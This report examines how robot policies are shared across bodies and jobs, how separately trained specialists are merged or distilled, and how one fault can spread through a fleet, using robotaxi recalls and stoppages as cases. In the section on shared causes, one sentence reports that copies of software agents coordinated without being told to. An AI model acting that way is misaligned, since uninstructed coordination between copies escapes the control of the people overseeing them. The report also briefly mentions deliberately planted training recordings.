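| RoboCasa | Ordinary | 54.2% | 50.8% |
| RoboCasa | Reweighted | 55.6% | 55.0% |
| LIBERO | Ordinary | 98.3% | 96.2% |
| LIBERO | Reweighted | 97.8% | 97.4% |

With reweighting, pooling lowered the success rate on the real jobs by 3.3 points instead of 10.8. The remaining gap is eight successes in 240 attempts, which could be luck. Reweighting also improved the specialists, so part of its benefit is unrelated to different bodies. The method still depends on mostly competent demonstrations, because bad results can be recognisable too. For example, a robot that knocks over a vase produces a very distinctive image.

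Walking is a harder test, because a humanoid that uses another robot's movements may fall over. Xue, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion*, trained one policy on thousands of variations of an imaginary humanoid. They varied its masses, joint positions and hip angles, and locked some joints, leaving between 12 and 32 working. They kept every variation physically possible, since careless changes can give a limb a mass distribution that no real object could have. The policy receives joint readings in a common list of 32 slots, along with a note of which joints it can control.

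On 12 simulated humanoids, this policy reached about 85% of the performance of specialists trained for each one. It also controlled seven real humanoids without further training. When the researchers continued training the shared policy on a single robot, making it a specialist too, it outperformed that robot's original specialist by up to 10%. The researchers' overall claim combines both results, but they suit different operators. Using the shared policy as it is suits someone who needs a new robot to walk immediately, while the gain from further training matters to someone who can train for each model.

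In *Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies*, Spraggett (2025) compared a shared policy with specialists for individual robots at getting up after a fall. The seven simulated humanoids were between 48 and 81 centimetres tall and weighed between 2.8 and 7.9 kilograms. The shared policy moved only the shoulders, elbows, hips, knees and ankles, and had no input that identified the robot. It beat the specialist by 61 points on NUGUS, whose specialist had failed to learn the skill. It did worse than the specialists on the other six robots, by 20 points on Wolfgang, 18 on Bez2 and less than 15 on the rest.

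The policy was less reliable on robots it had not trained on. Spraggett trained it on six robots at a time and tested it on the seventh. Wolfgang got up 72% of the time, but the other six got up only 17% to 42% of the time. The paper's headline figure of 86% is also for Wolfgang, after training on four robots chosen to cover a continuous range of sizes and proportions. That figure is the best case, so it is a poor guide to how well the policy would work on an owner's new robot.

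### Why the comparisons disagree

Overlap between tasks explains some of the differences. Korniak and colleagues found that a critic trained on a spatula helped a robot lift a knife more than a critic trained on a box did, because long, thin objects need a similar grip. Practice in more scenes helped mostly with new scenes, while practice with more objects eventually helped with both new objects and new scenes. A warehouse that wants its arms to handle unfamiliar goods should therefore vary the goods before it varies the lighting and shelves.

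The robots' bodies also need to overlap. When Spraggett's policy was trained on three very different robots, with none of intermediate build, it got an unfamiliar robot up at most 16% of the time. Success was much higher when the training included intermediate robots. Adding the most unusual bodies to a good training set made the results slightly worse, perhaps because those bodies need a different way of getting up. Gradients from a similar body are more likely to move the parameters in a helpful direction than gradients from an extreme one.

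The amount of training may matter just as much, and studies set it differently. The BeingBeyond team doubled the training when one policy had to learn two benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues gave every policy 60,000 steps, so their generalist had to learn from five sources in the same number of steps that each specialist had for one. Spraggett also used the same settings for shared and specialist policies, so each robot got about a sixth of the practice when six shared a policy. The two studies that kept total training equal found the larger losses from sharing. Those losses combine interference with a lack of practice, and the published tests can't separate the two effects.

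Both choices of budget are fair. Training five specialists for 60,000 steps each takes five times as much computing as training one generalist for 60,000, so an operator with a fixed computing budget might accept a lower success rate from the generalist. But an operator who wants the best robot needs to know how good the shared policy becomes when it gets as much practice at each job as a specialist does. Xue and colleagues' fine-tuning gives some indication, since extra training on one body turned a deficit of about 15% into a lead.

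Earlier training on other data also matters. When the BeingBeyond team left out the large collection of human and robot recordings, the specialists still learned reasonably well, but the generalist got much worse. A policy that can already recognise and reach for handles probably needs smaller changes for each new body, so the changes for different bodies conflict less.

Filtering clearly helped in Zhang and colleagues' tests, which kept the model and the robots the same. It is harder to judge how much the shared action format helped, because all of these projects used some kind of common format on both sides of each comparison. A direct test would train two generalist models on the same recordings, one with matching joints in the same positions in the action format and one without.

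For robots that do related jobs with similar bodies, the most promising approach is to train one policy broadly, then adapt it for each role and keep the original in case a robot has to change jobs. If the jobs or bodies have little in common, the main reason to share a policy is that it is cheaper to train and maintain.

### New limits for a new body

A common format ensures that a command reaches the right joint, but not that the movement is possible or safe there. Reach is the simplest example. Suppose an arm has an upper part 40 centimetres long and a forearm of 30 centimetres. With the elbow straight, the hand is 70 centimetres from the shoulder. With the elbow bent by an angle θ, the distance d is given by

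d² = 0.4² + 0.3² + 2 × 0.4 × 0.3 × cos θ.

If the elbow can bend by 120 degrees, the hand can come within 36 centimetres of the shoulder. If the elbow can bend by only 90 degrees, the hand has to stay at least 50 centimetres away. So the first arm can reach a box 40 centimetres from the shoulder but the second can't, although their parts are the same length.

A path can fail even when the arm can reach both ends. The second arm can put its hand 60 centimetres to the left or right of its shoulder, but a straight line between those points passes through the space it can't enter. A policy learned on the first arm might send the hand straight across. A 2026 method from EPFL addresses this problem by mapping each arm's joint limits, so that a skill can move between arms of different designs. Software can then look for a route that uses only positions the arm can reach, or establish before the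 robot moves that no such route exists.

A joint speed that is safe beside a person on one robot may be unsafe on a robot with longer arms, because the hand moves faster. If a shoulder turns at 1 radian (about 57 degrees) per second, a hand half a metre away moves at 0.5 metres per second, and a hand 0.9 metres away moves at 0.9. With the same moving mass, the longer arm has 3.24 times as much energy when it hits something, because energy grows with the square of speed. If each robot takes a tenth of a second to react, the first hand travels 5 centimetres in that time and the second travels 9.

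Force commands have a similar problem. If a policy learns to close a gripper at half strength around a milk carton, a gripper with a maximum of 20 newtons will apply 10, but one with a maximum of 100 will apply 50, which may crush the carton or a finger. The format could specify newtons instead of a fraction, but then a weak gripper might receive a command it can't carry out and drop what it is holding.

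The research projects only partly deal with these limits. In Spraggett's experiments, the simulator stopped joints from going beyond their range, so the policy never had to learn where the limits were. Xue and colleagues include each joint's range, top speed and maximum torque (turning force) in their description of a body. They scale the torque limits with the robot's total weight, which is a rule of thumb for training walking robots and not a measure of what is safe near people. Li and colleagues' vision model predicts contact points that show where to grip an object and at what angle, but the robot's own policy has to work out depth, gripper opening and collisions.

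Masks and common formats don't supply safety limits, so engineers have to set limits for each body. The safest place to enforce them is in a separate program between the policy and the motors, where an update to the shared policy can't remove them. In Li and colleagues' software, the limits would fit well in the layer that translates standard commands for each robot, which is the only part engineers need to write for a new robot.

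Limits on speed and force can also make a transferred skill fail. If the program slows a long arm to a safe speed, the policy may begin to tip the bottle before the hand reaches the glass. Engineers need to test the skill on the receiving robot with its limits switched on, and train it further if the slower or weaker movement no longer completes the task.

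## How separately trained specialists can be combined

Training one policy on every job at once requires an operator to gather all the recordings in one place, and training on one job may interfere with performance on another. An operator can instead train a specialist for each job and combine the specialists later. For example, a warehouse operator might have good picking and packing policies, trained months apart, and want every arm to have both skills. Engineers could store each skill in a separate module and switch between them, merge the specialists' parameters, or use the specialists to train a new policy.

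### Exchanging modules

Ge, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Lightweight Learner for Shared Knowledge Lifelong Learning*, proposed a challenge called SKILL. Identical agents (here, computer programs) learn different tasks in different places, then share what they have learned until every agent can do every task.

All the agents share the same frozen backbone, an image-recognition network with 22.9 million parameters. It converts each picture into a list of 2,048 numbers. For each new task, an agent trains only a small module, mainly a final layer that turns this list into an answer, such as the species of a flower. Because every agent has the same backbone, a module from one agent works in all the others without adjustment.

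Each module also comes with an "anchor" that describes the pictures it is meant for, so the receiving agent can choose which module to use. In one version of the method, the anchor is a set of 25 clusters that show where the task's training pictures fall in the space of 2,048 numbers. For each new picture, the agent finds the nearest cluster among all the anchors it has received and loads the module for that cluster's task. In another version, the agents share five pictures from each class, and the receiver uses them to work out which task a new picture most resembles.

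The researchers tested this on 102 image-classification tasks with 5,033 classes and about two million training pictures. The agents had to work out which task each test picture came from, and their average accuracy was between 67% and 72%, depending on the version. The best of eight established methods for learning tasks in sequence reached 56%, even though the researchers supplied the task for each picture. But that method used a different backbone, so the difference in accuracy may not be due to the modules alone.

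The most accurate version also learned a small correction for every neuron in the backbone. This took about 90 times as much computing and raised average accuracy by only about three points, but accuracy on pictures from car dashboards rose by 32 points. The backbone had learned from ordinary photographs, and a module can only use what its backbone detects.

Each task required 0.8 to 1.8 megabytes of communication, compared with about 92 megabytes for the whole backbone. Ge and colleagues report that N agents learned more than 0.99N times as fast as one. They counted arithmetic operations instead of timing the agents, and treated each byte sent as 1,000 operations. For the version that shares pictures, the speedup appears to be closer to 0.96N by their own counts, because communication makes up about 4% of each agent's total operations.

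Adding a module doesn't change the others, so they don't interfere with each other. But choosing the right module becomes harder as they accumulate. The choice was always correct with one task, and correct 85% to 87% of the time with 102. Ge and colleagues judged 500 tasks to be realistic, but if the straight line they fitted to the decline for the cluster version held that far, the choice would be correct only about 35% of the time.

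Modules also keep skills separate, so a new picking module doesn't make a packing module better. An agent can still benefit somewhat from earlier modules by using parts of them as a starting point. With three pictures per class, agents classified indoor scenes with 71% accuracy when they started from a module for rooms in houses, compared with 52% from a random start. The same technique made no difference in a similar test with household products.

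SKILL is evidence that agents can exchange modules using few resources, but it tested image classification, not robots. It also assumed that every agent could reach all the others and that tasks had clear boundaries. Those boundaries can be unclear in robot work. For example, a warehouse arm that takes an item off a shelf, turns it to find the label and puts it in a box could be doing one task or three.

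### When the wrong module controls a robot

When a robot uses the wrong module, its movements can change the situation it faces next, whereas a program that mislabels a picture of a rose can start afresh with the next picture. An arm that loads its packing module when it should be picking might knock the item off the shelf, and switching to the right module won't put it back. The wrong module could also make the arm handle a wine glass with a force that suits a cardboard box.

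Suppose each module succeeds at its own job 95% of the time, and an order consists of five jobs in a row. If the robot always chooses the right module, it completes 77% of orders. If it chooses the right module only 87% of the time and any wrong choice makes the order fail, it completes 39%.

Treating every wrong choice of specialist as a failure is realistic for some policies. In *MergeVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained specialists on four groups of simulated tasks from LIBERO, and none of them ever succeeded on another group's tasks. The researchers also compared two ways for a combined policy to recognise its task from the first camera images and the instruction. With the same skills, the policy succeeded on 98.8% of attempts in one group of tasks when it used the better method, and on none when it used the other, which often picked the wrong specialist.

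A fleet manager can avoid much of this risk by telling the robot which module to use when it assigns the job. If the robot has to choose, it should be able to stop when no module fits. The agents in SKILL always used the nearest anchor, however far away it was, so they would have applied a module even to a task that no module had been trained for.

### Adding up what specialists have learned

Model merging avoids the choice by combining the specialists' parameters into one policy. The usual method needs specialists that all started from the same base. If θ₀ is the base's list of parameters and Δₖ is the change that training made to specialist k, the merged policy has the parameters

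θ = θ₀ + α(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_K),

where K is the number of specialists and α is a scaling factor. Setting α to 1/K gives the average of the specialists.

Suppose a base policy has two parameters, (1.0, 0.5). Training on picking changes them by (+0.4, +0.2), and training on packing changes them by (−0.4, 0). The changes add up to (0, +0.2), so with α = 1 the merged parameters are (1.0, 0.7). The merged policy keeps the change to the second parameter from picking, but the two changes to the first parameter cancel out, so it stays at 1.0 for any value of α.

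Merging can also fail when the specialists produce the same output, because the order of the units inside a network is arbitrary. Suppose a policy should produce the movement 2x₁, where x₁ is the distance to a box, and should ignore x₂, the brightness of the room. One specialist holds x₁ in its first unit and x₂ in its second, and multiplies them by 2 and 0. Another holds them in the opposite order and multiplies its units by 0 and 2. Both produce 2x₁. If engineers average the parameters, each unit holds half of x₁ plus half of x₂, and both multipliers become 1. The merged policy then produces x₁ + x₂, so the arm moves further when the room is brighter.

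*Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (2023) addressed this problem with FLEET-MERGE, an early method that accounts for the arbitrary order of units. The researchers applied it to recurrent networks, which carry memory from one moment to the next, and tested it on 50 simulated tasks. Later projects mostly start from a large pretrained VLA. Matching units is then less of a problem, because every specialist begins with them in the same order and fine-tuning rarely rearranges them.

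### Why merged VLAs failed

Specialists trained from the same starting model can still fail when merged. When Fu and colleagues applied standard merging to two existing kinds of vision-language-action model (VLA), the success rate on the four groups of LIBERO tasks fell to zero, from 76.5% for one and 98.5% for the other.

They found two causes. The first was in the part of the policy that processes images and language, where the specialists had changed mostly different parameters. To measure this, they counted a parameter as relevant to a task if

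|Δ_task| > 0.6 × |Δ_merged − Δ_task|,

meaning that the specialist's own change was large compared with what the others had added. If picking changes a parameter by 0.4 and packing changes it by 0.1, the merged change is 0.5. The parameter is relevant to picking, because 0.4 is more than 0.6 × 0.1, but not to packing, because 0.1 is less than 0.6 × 0.4. With four specialists, more than 75% of the parameters were relevant to only one of them. The exact share depends on the 0.6, but it means that most of what merging adds to a policy is useless or harmful for any particular task.

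MergeVLA therefore stores a mask for each task, which resets the irrelevant parameters to their base values while the robot does that task. In the example, the parameter would keep its merged value for picking and return to its base value for packing.

The other cause was the part of the model that produces movements. In one of the two VLAs, this part was trained from scratch for each specialist, so the versions had no common starting point, and they differed most in the last layers. With masks alone, the success rate stayed at zero. Fu and colleagues redesigned this part to depend more on the image and language signals, then averaged most of its layers but kept a separate final block for each task.

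With these changes, separate specialists succeeded 96.7% of the time and the combined policy 90.2%. Most of the loss was on long jobs, where success fell from 95.0% to 79.4%. The combined policy has 0.70 billion parameters, compared with 2.72 billion for four separate policies. But it still has to recognise its task in order to choose a mask and a final block, so it can still choose the wrong ones.

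The researchers also merged specialists for three different two-armed robots in simulation. When all three robots did the same job, the combined policy succeeded about 88% of the time, matching the specialists. When each robot had its own job, the combined policy succeeded 70.7% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the specialists, and it needed three separate final network blocks for each robot. With only two separate network blocks per robot, it never passed a block from one hand to the other. Robots could share less of the policy when their bodies and jobs differed more.

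### Training specialists so that they can merge

*Train Together or Merge Later?* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes PolicyWeave, which keeps an existing VLA's design but changes how its specialists train. The two projects come from the same laboratory at the University of Queensland.

A VLA has layers that translate between physical movements and the network's internal numbers, and a scale for converting one into the other. If each specialist changes this translation during training, its other layers can change to compensate. Suppose two specialists should both move an arm 40 centimetres. One multiplies its input by 1 inside the network and by 1 again at the output, while the other multiplies by 0.5 and then by 2. Both produce the right movement, but averaging their parameters gives 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125, so the merged policy moves the arm 45 centimetres.

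PolicyWeave prevents this by freezing the translation, so that all the specialists share it. Each specialist trains only a small set of added parameters in the layers between input and output. The researchers tested this on 18 jobs in a simulated kitchen, with 50 demonstrations of each. Freezing the translation did not harm the specialists, which succeeded 65.6% of the time, compared with 64.1% when they could adjust it. It also raised the average success rate of four standard merging methods from 17.0% to 52.8%. In one job, moving an object from a counter to a stove, the merged policy let the robot's wheeled base drift 54 centimetres when the specialists had adjusted their own translations. With a shared translation, the base stayed within a millimetre of its starting point.

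The remaining loss comes from specialists whose skills are irrelevant to the current job. PolicyWeave therefore chooses which specialists to merge at the start of each attempt. It passes the first camera images and the instruction through the base policy, then scores each specialist by how strongly its parameter changes respond to these inputs. Eight layers contribute to the score. If the same specialist still ranks first no matter which one of these layers is left out, the robot uses that specialist alone. Otherwise, it blends the leading specialists in proportion to their scores, so scores of 6 and 4 give a mix of 60% and 40%. This raised the success rate on the kitchen jobs to 64.7%, almost as high as that of the separate specialists.

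The researchers then trained each specialist further with reinforcement learning. The specialists improved to 76.2% and their combination to 74.1%. A joint policy, trained further on all 18 jobs for a similar number of steps, improved only from 58.1% to 60.7%. This is the best evidence here for training specialists first and combining them later. The comparison somewhat favours the specialists, because the joint policy started from a model that the benchmark's developers had trained, and Zhang and colleagues could pick the best version of each specialist separately.

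PolicyWeave succeeded 75.4% of the time on ten long LIBERO jobs, compared with 80.8% for the separate specialists, but this is limited evidence about merging because it rarely blended specialists. It used an average of 1.076 specialists per attempt, so at most 38 of the 500 attempts involved any blending. In the rest, the robot ran one specialist, as it would with modules. When PolicyWeave had to blend two specialists every time, success fell to 66.2%. Standard methods that merged all ten specialists into one fixed policy reached at most 28.2%, even with a shared translation.

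### Specialists as teachers

In distillation, a single policy, the student, learns from all the specialists, so the robot doesn't have to choose between them while it works. *GeoMerge-OPD* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) combines distillation with merging. It first merges the specialists into a student, then uses the specialists to correct the student's mistakes.

They tested it on a simulated humanoid with three jobs: bending to pick something up, closing a door and opening an oven. The merged policy failed at the first job because the robot kept trying to walk when it had to stand still and bend. The specialist for that job never did this. Closing the door requires walking, and the parameter changes from the door and pick-up specialists had pulled the robot's behaviour in nearly opposite directions.

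The researchers traced this to each specialist responding very strongly to a few patterns in its input. Five patterns accounted for 93% of the response in a typical layer of the door specialist. They retrained the specialists with a penalty that spread the response more evenly, reducing that share to 14%. The best standard merge succeeded in 12 of 30 attempts with the retrained specialists, up from 4 with the ordinary ones.

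In the distillation stage, the student attempts each job, and the system saves what the robot observed whenever it planned a new movement. The student then plans again from these saved observations. Like Wang and colleagues' policy, it builds up each movement in a series of refining steps (ten here), and at each one the specialist for that job indicates the correction it would have made. Training reduces the average of

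w × ‖v_student − v_specialist‖²,

where v is the correction that each policy would make and w is a weight for that step.

Like the human corrections in HG-DAgger, learning from the student's own attempts covers situations the student handles badly, such as having taken an unwanted step forward. When the researchers used observations from recorded demonstrations instead, successes fell from 26 to 20 out of 30 attempts.

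The student succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts, a small loss compared with the separate specialists, which succeeded in all 30. Its starting point mattered a great deal. When the same specialists taught a student that started from the original base, it succeeded in 9 attempts, and one that started from a merge of ordinary specialists succeeded in 7. Joint training on demonstrations, starting from the same merge as the successful student, led to 22 successes. The gap between 22 and 26 could easily be luck, so these tests don't establish that distillation is better than joint training from a good starting point.

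On LIBERO, the distilled student succeeded 97.1% of the time and the specialists 99.3%. When the researchers changed the objects, positions, instructions or surroundings, the student succeeded more often than the specialists, at 67.3% against 53.7%. Joint training brought a similar improvement, which suggests that the improvement comes from learning many jobs, regardless of the training method.

Distillation takes much more practice than merging. The simulated student made 6,000 attempts. A real humanoid would need 200 hours to make that many at two minutes each, and some of the early attempts would end in falls. Someone also has to tell the system which specialist should correct each attempt.

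### Simulation and real robots

The table shows how much skill survived when each method combined its specialists.

| Method | Test | Separate specialists | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| MergeVLA | LIBERO (simulation) | 96.7% | 90.2% |
| PolicyWeave | 18 kitchen jobs, after extra practice (simulation) | 76.2% | 74.1% |
| PolicyWeave | 10 long jobs (simulation) | 80.8% | 75.4% |
| GeoMerge-OPD | 3 humanoid jobs (simulation) | 100% | 86.7% |
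| GeoMerge-OPD | LIBERO (simulation) | 99.3% | 97.1% |
| MergeVLA | 3 jobs with cubes (real arm) | 90% | 90% |
| PolicyWeave | 4 tabletop jobs (real arm) | not reported | 67.5% |
| GeoMerge-OPD | 2 jobs with boxes (real humanoid) | 90% | 85% |

The evidence from real robots is encouraging but limited. Only two of the tests compare the same robot before and after combination, and combined policies made just 80 attempts in total. The MergeVLA arm picked up, pushed or stacked small cubes with a 90% success rate, which fell to 66.7% under a simpler merging rule. In the humanoid test, a Unitree G1 pushed one box and lifted another without walking, so the test did not include the conflict between walking and standing still that had ruined the simulated merge.

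On the real arm, PolicyWeave did better than two jointly trained policies, which succeeded 42.5% and 48.8% of the time. It identified the right specialist in every attempt. But without a score for the separate specialists, the test can't show how much skill was lost in combining them.

The tests on real robots combined at most four jobs, and none combined specialists from different kinds of robot. A warehouse could reasonably try these methods on a few related jobs for one model of robot arm, but for dozens of jobs or a mixed fleet it would be relying on results from simulations.

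### The "collective AI" proposal

*A collective AI via lifelong learning and sharing at the edge* (Soltoggio, Ben-Iwhiwhu and colleagues, 2024) envisages AI systems exchanging skills on a much larger scale, without a central operator. Each system would keep learning throughout its working life and share what it learns. Ge and Itti, who both worked on SKILL, are among the co-authors.

The units could be robots. Andrea Soltoggio of Loughborough University argued in a TNW interview (2024) that healthcare robots need both lifelong learning and knowledge sharing. Without lifelong learning they wouldn't adapt to individual patients, and "without knowledge sharing, learning may take too long". For example, a robot that had learned to help one patient out of bed could pass the skill to other robots and keep adapting to its own patients.

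Loughborough University's *Top computer scientists say the future of artificial intelligence is similar to that of Star Trek* reports that the researchers compare a network of AI units that share skills to the Borg, fictional beings that share one mind. The proposed safeguard is for each unit to keep its own objectives and independence. No single system would then control the whole network, and a unit could decline a skill that didn't suit its purpose.

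That safeguard is hard to build because a robot policy doesn't store skills and objectives separately. If a packing specialist has learned to prioritise speed over care, a robot that copies its module will also pack carelessly, whatever its owner wants. For independence to offer much protection, each robot would need to be able to test a new skill against its own objectives before using it, and to detect malicious contributions.

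SKILL also shows a tension in the proposal. Its agents broadcast everything and accepted every module they received, so they ended up identical, which is efficient but leaves little independence. This design did not test how agents might decide when to share or what to leave out. Nor did the merging and distillation experiments, in which the researchers chose which specialists to combine. Researchers have yet to show that robots with different owners and objectives can choose what to accept from one another, keep learning for years and stay safe.

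### Keeping a common base

An operator that wants to combine its specialists' skills later has to plan for this before training them. If the picking and packing policies start from different models, their parameters don't correspond to each other. Even if they start from the same model, they may become impossible to merge if each one changes how it translates between numbers and movements. The operator should train every specialist from the same base model, freeze the parts they all rely on, and keep a copy of the original base.

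The base is also hard to replace. Suppose a parameter is 1.0 in the base, and packing practice raises it to 1.4. If the operator switches to a new base in which that parameter is 0.7, adding the same 0.4 gives 1.1, which may not work at all. Every module or specialist would need testing on the new base, and probably more training.

Specialists without a common base can still contribute. Engineers can train a new policy on any recordings they have kept of the specialists, or use distillation, since a student can learn from a teacher's movements without sharing its parameters. Both methods require more training, and therefore more data or practice. Swapping modules or adding up parameter changes takes less work but requires a common base, and any flaw in that base will be present in every specialist built on it.

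## How one fault can reach every robot

A flaw in a shared policy can start with a wrong label. Suppose a packing arm cracks a bottle by pushing it too hard, and the person labelling the attempts misses the crack and records a success. One bad recording among thousands would probably have no effect. But if the labeller always misses cracks on the underside, many hard pushes end up in the training data as successes, and the next version of the policy pushes a little harder. It also packs a little faster, so the operator's figures improve, and all 20 arms receive it overnight. They then make more hard pushes, which add more mislabelled recordings to the training data. Somebody could also plant such recordings deliberately.

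A coding error spreads more directly because it needs no training. If a policy sets a 50-newton gripper to 40% of its strength, the gripper should apply 20 newtons. If a programmer changes the translating software so that it treats the 40 as newtons, every arm will grip twice as hard from its first movement after the update. That makes the error easier to notice than the cracked bottles, which turn up one at a time in customers' boxes.

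Both kinds of fault can spread faster than people can check for them. A new policy typically reached Wang and colleagues' robots in under a minute. A fleet as busy as Yu and colleagues' would make more than 1,400 attempts in its first hour of running a faulty policy.

### What a shared cause does to the odds

Operators count on spare robots to cover for broken ones. If two robots each fail with probability 0.01 on a given day, and their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or one day in 10,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each robot's failures come from a cause that stops both. This common-cause failure has a probability of 0.001, and each robot fails for reasons of its own with probability 0.009. The probability of losing both is

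0.001 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011,

which is about 11 times as high.

Adding a third robot barely helps, because the probability of losing all three is still 0.001. If every failure were independent, it would be one in a million. Halving the share of failures with a common cause helps much more: with only two robots, it cuts the probability of losing both to about 0.0006.

A shared cause hardly changes the average number of failures, so an operator that looks only at average downtime will miss its effect. A fleet of 20 such robots has about 0.2 failures a day with or without the shared cause, but with it, all 20 stop together about one day in 1,000. By the same arithmetic, the two generalists that were each out of action 10% of the time would both be out of action 1% of the time if their failures were independent, 1.8% if a tenth of their failures had a common cause, and about 5% if half did.

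This model assumes that robots don't otherwise affect one another, but robots with the same policy can, for example, all take the same detour around a jam and cause another one. Copies of a program may also coordinate without being told to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that software agents had done this in July, though no robots were involved.

### A software release that sent cars past school buses

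The best public record of fleet-wide faults comes from robotaxis, which are driverless cars that carry paying passengers. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, described one such fault to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus. The car then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

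Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and recorded the first known case on 22 September. All 3,067 of its cars that could drive without a person on board had the fault, but it appeared only when a car met a school bus in certain circumstances. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a correction in stages between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

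Cars were still passing buses after the remedy. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents it had identified happened afterwards. That doesn't prove the cars got worse, since the period after the remedy was much longer and the fleet had grown.

At least one of those incidents had a different cause. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator. Correcting the software's priorities can't prevent that mistake, so a regulator that counts only how often cars pass school buses can't tell whether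 the original fault has returned.

### Two mass stoppages

The school-bus fault affected cars one at a time, but in Wuhan many cars failed together. On 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped in the middle of roads. Police received the first reports at 8:57 p.m., according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). GDN Online reports that at least 100 vehicles stopped, that police blamed a "system failure" and that nobody was injured.

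Neither Baidu nor the Chinese government had explained the cause by late July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). A Chinese commentary, 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), claims that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers and followed a rule to stop where they were. If so, each car did what its designers intended, and the danger arose because the rule was unsafe in moving traffic and every car followed it at once.

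Baidu suspended the service the next day, and the authorities stopped issuing new robotaxi licences until after an industry-wide safety review. The cars were back in three districts of Wuhan by 3 August, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). Without a published cause, outsiders can't judge whether Baidu has removed the fault. The commentary also describes a draft national standard that would require a car's own software to respond sensibly when communications or remote help fail.

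Waymo's cars stopped across San Francisco on 20 December 2025 after a power cut that, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), hit nearly a third of the city. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the cars handled 7,000 dark signals. But their requests overwhelmed the remote workers, Smart Cities Dive reports, and Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and brought the cars back in waves.

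If 1,000 cars each send one question an hour, and each answer takes 20 seconds, six people can keep up. If a blackout makes every car send a question every five minutes, the service needs 67 people.

GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine *Fast Company*, reports that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more nearly 1,600 times. People had to remove about 60 cars by hand, and one car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Waymo responded with a fleet-wide update to make the cars cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out, and it also changed its emergency procedures.

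### How far cars resemble robot arms

The lessons from these stoppages apply fairly directly to other robots. A lost connection would have stopped all 96 of Yu and colleagues' phone-packing robots at once, much as the commentary claims happened in Wuhan, though a stopped arm at a table is less dangerous than a stopped car in traffic. Anyone who assigns a few human helpers to many robots also assumes, as Waymo did, that the robots will need help at different times.

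The school-bus fault resembles interference, because a change to one ability spoiled another. Waymo's engineers could trace it to a prediction and a rule about blocking buses. A VLA that turns images directly into movements might have no such parts to inspect, so engineers would have to find the cause by testing it on many examples.

Robotaxis also have more people watching them than warehouse arms do. School buses carry cameras that record passing cars, and police issue citations. No one issues a citation when an arm cracks a bottle, so a similar fault in a warehouse could last longer. The robotaxi cases are therefore good evidence of how faults spread, but weaker evidence of how often object-handling policies will have them.

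### Releasing an update in stages

The simplest protection is a staged rollout, in which an operator sends an update to a few robots first and to the rest only after checking it. For example, a fleet might have 1,000 robots that each work 20 hours a day, and a faulty update might make each robot damage something once every 1,000 working hours. If every robot gets the update at once, the operator can expect 20 accidents on the first day. If only ten robots get it, they will cause one accident every five days on average, and the operator can stop the rollout after the first.

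But a small first stage can miss a rare fault. If a fault appears once every H hours on average, the chance of seeing it at least once in T hours of work is

1 − e^(−T/H).

| Fault appears once every | 10 robots for 1 day | 10 robots for 5 days | 100 robots for 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 86% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 hours | 18% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 hours | 2% | 10% | 63% |

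The school-bus fault appeared rarely. Nearly a month passed between release and broad deployment without a known case. Waymo's 3,067 cars then received 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November, or roughly one per 13,000 car-days. At that rate, a month-long trial with 100 cars would have had only about a one-in-five chance of producing a citation. A trial during the school holidays would have found nothing. During term, closer monitoring would have improved the chance of finding the fault, since the first known case led to no citation.

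The robots in the first stage therefore need to meet the full range of work, so a warehouse should include every role and every type of body. It should also check each kind of item separately, since Korniak and colleagues' policy improved on average but got much worse at lifting wine bottles. Keeping some robots on the old version and giving them the same work also helps. If breakages rise in both groups, something else, such as a delivery of thin glass, is more likely to be the cause than the update.

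### Undoing an update or restricting the work

Rollback, which means returning the robots to an earlier version, is quick if the operator has kept that version and any task modules that depend on its backbone. For a learned policy, the operator also has to set aside every recording the faulty version made. If the hard pushes stay in the store of successes, the next round of training will bring the fault back. Engineers therefore need to know which version of the policy made each recording.

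Rolling back to an earlier software version doesn't help if that version has the same fault. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), seven Waymo cars drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May 2026. The recall covered 3,871 cars and driving systems dating back to March 2022, so Waymo probably had no recent version without the problem. The company restricted freeway driving on 19 May, began updating the software on 16 June, and started returning to freeways on 25 June.

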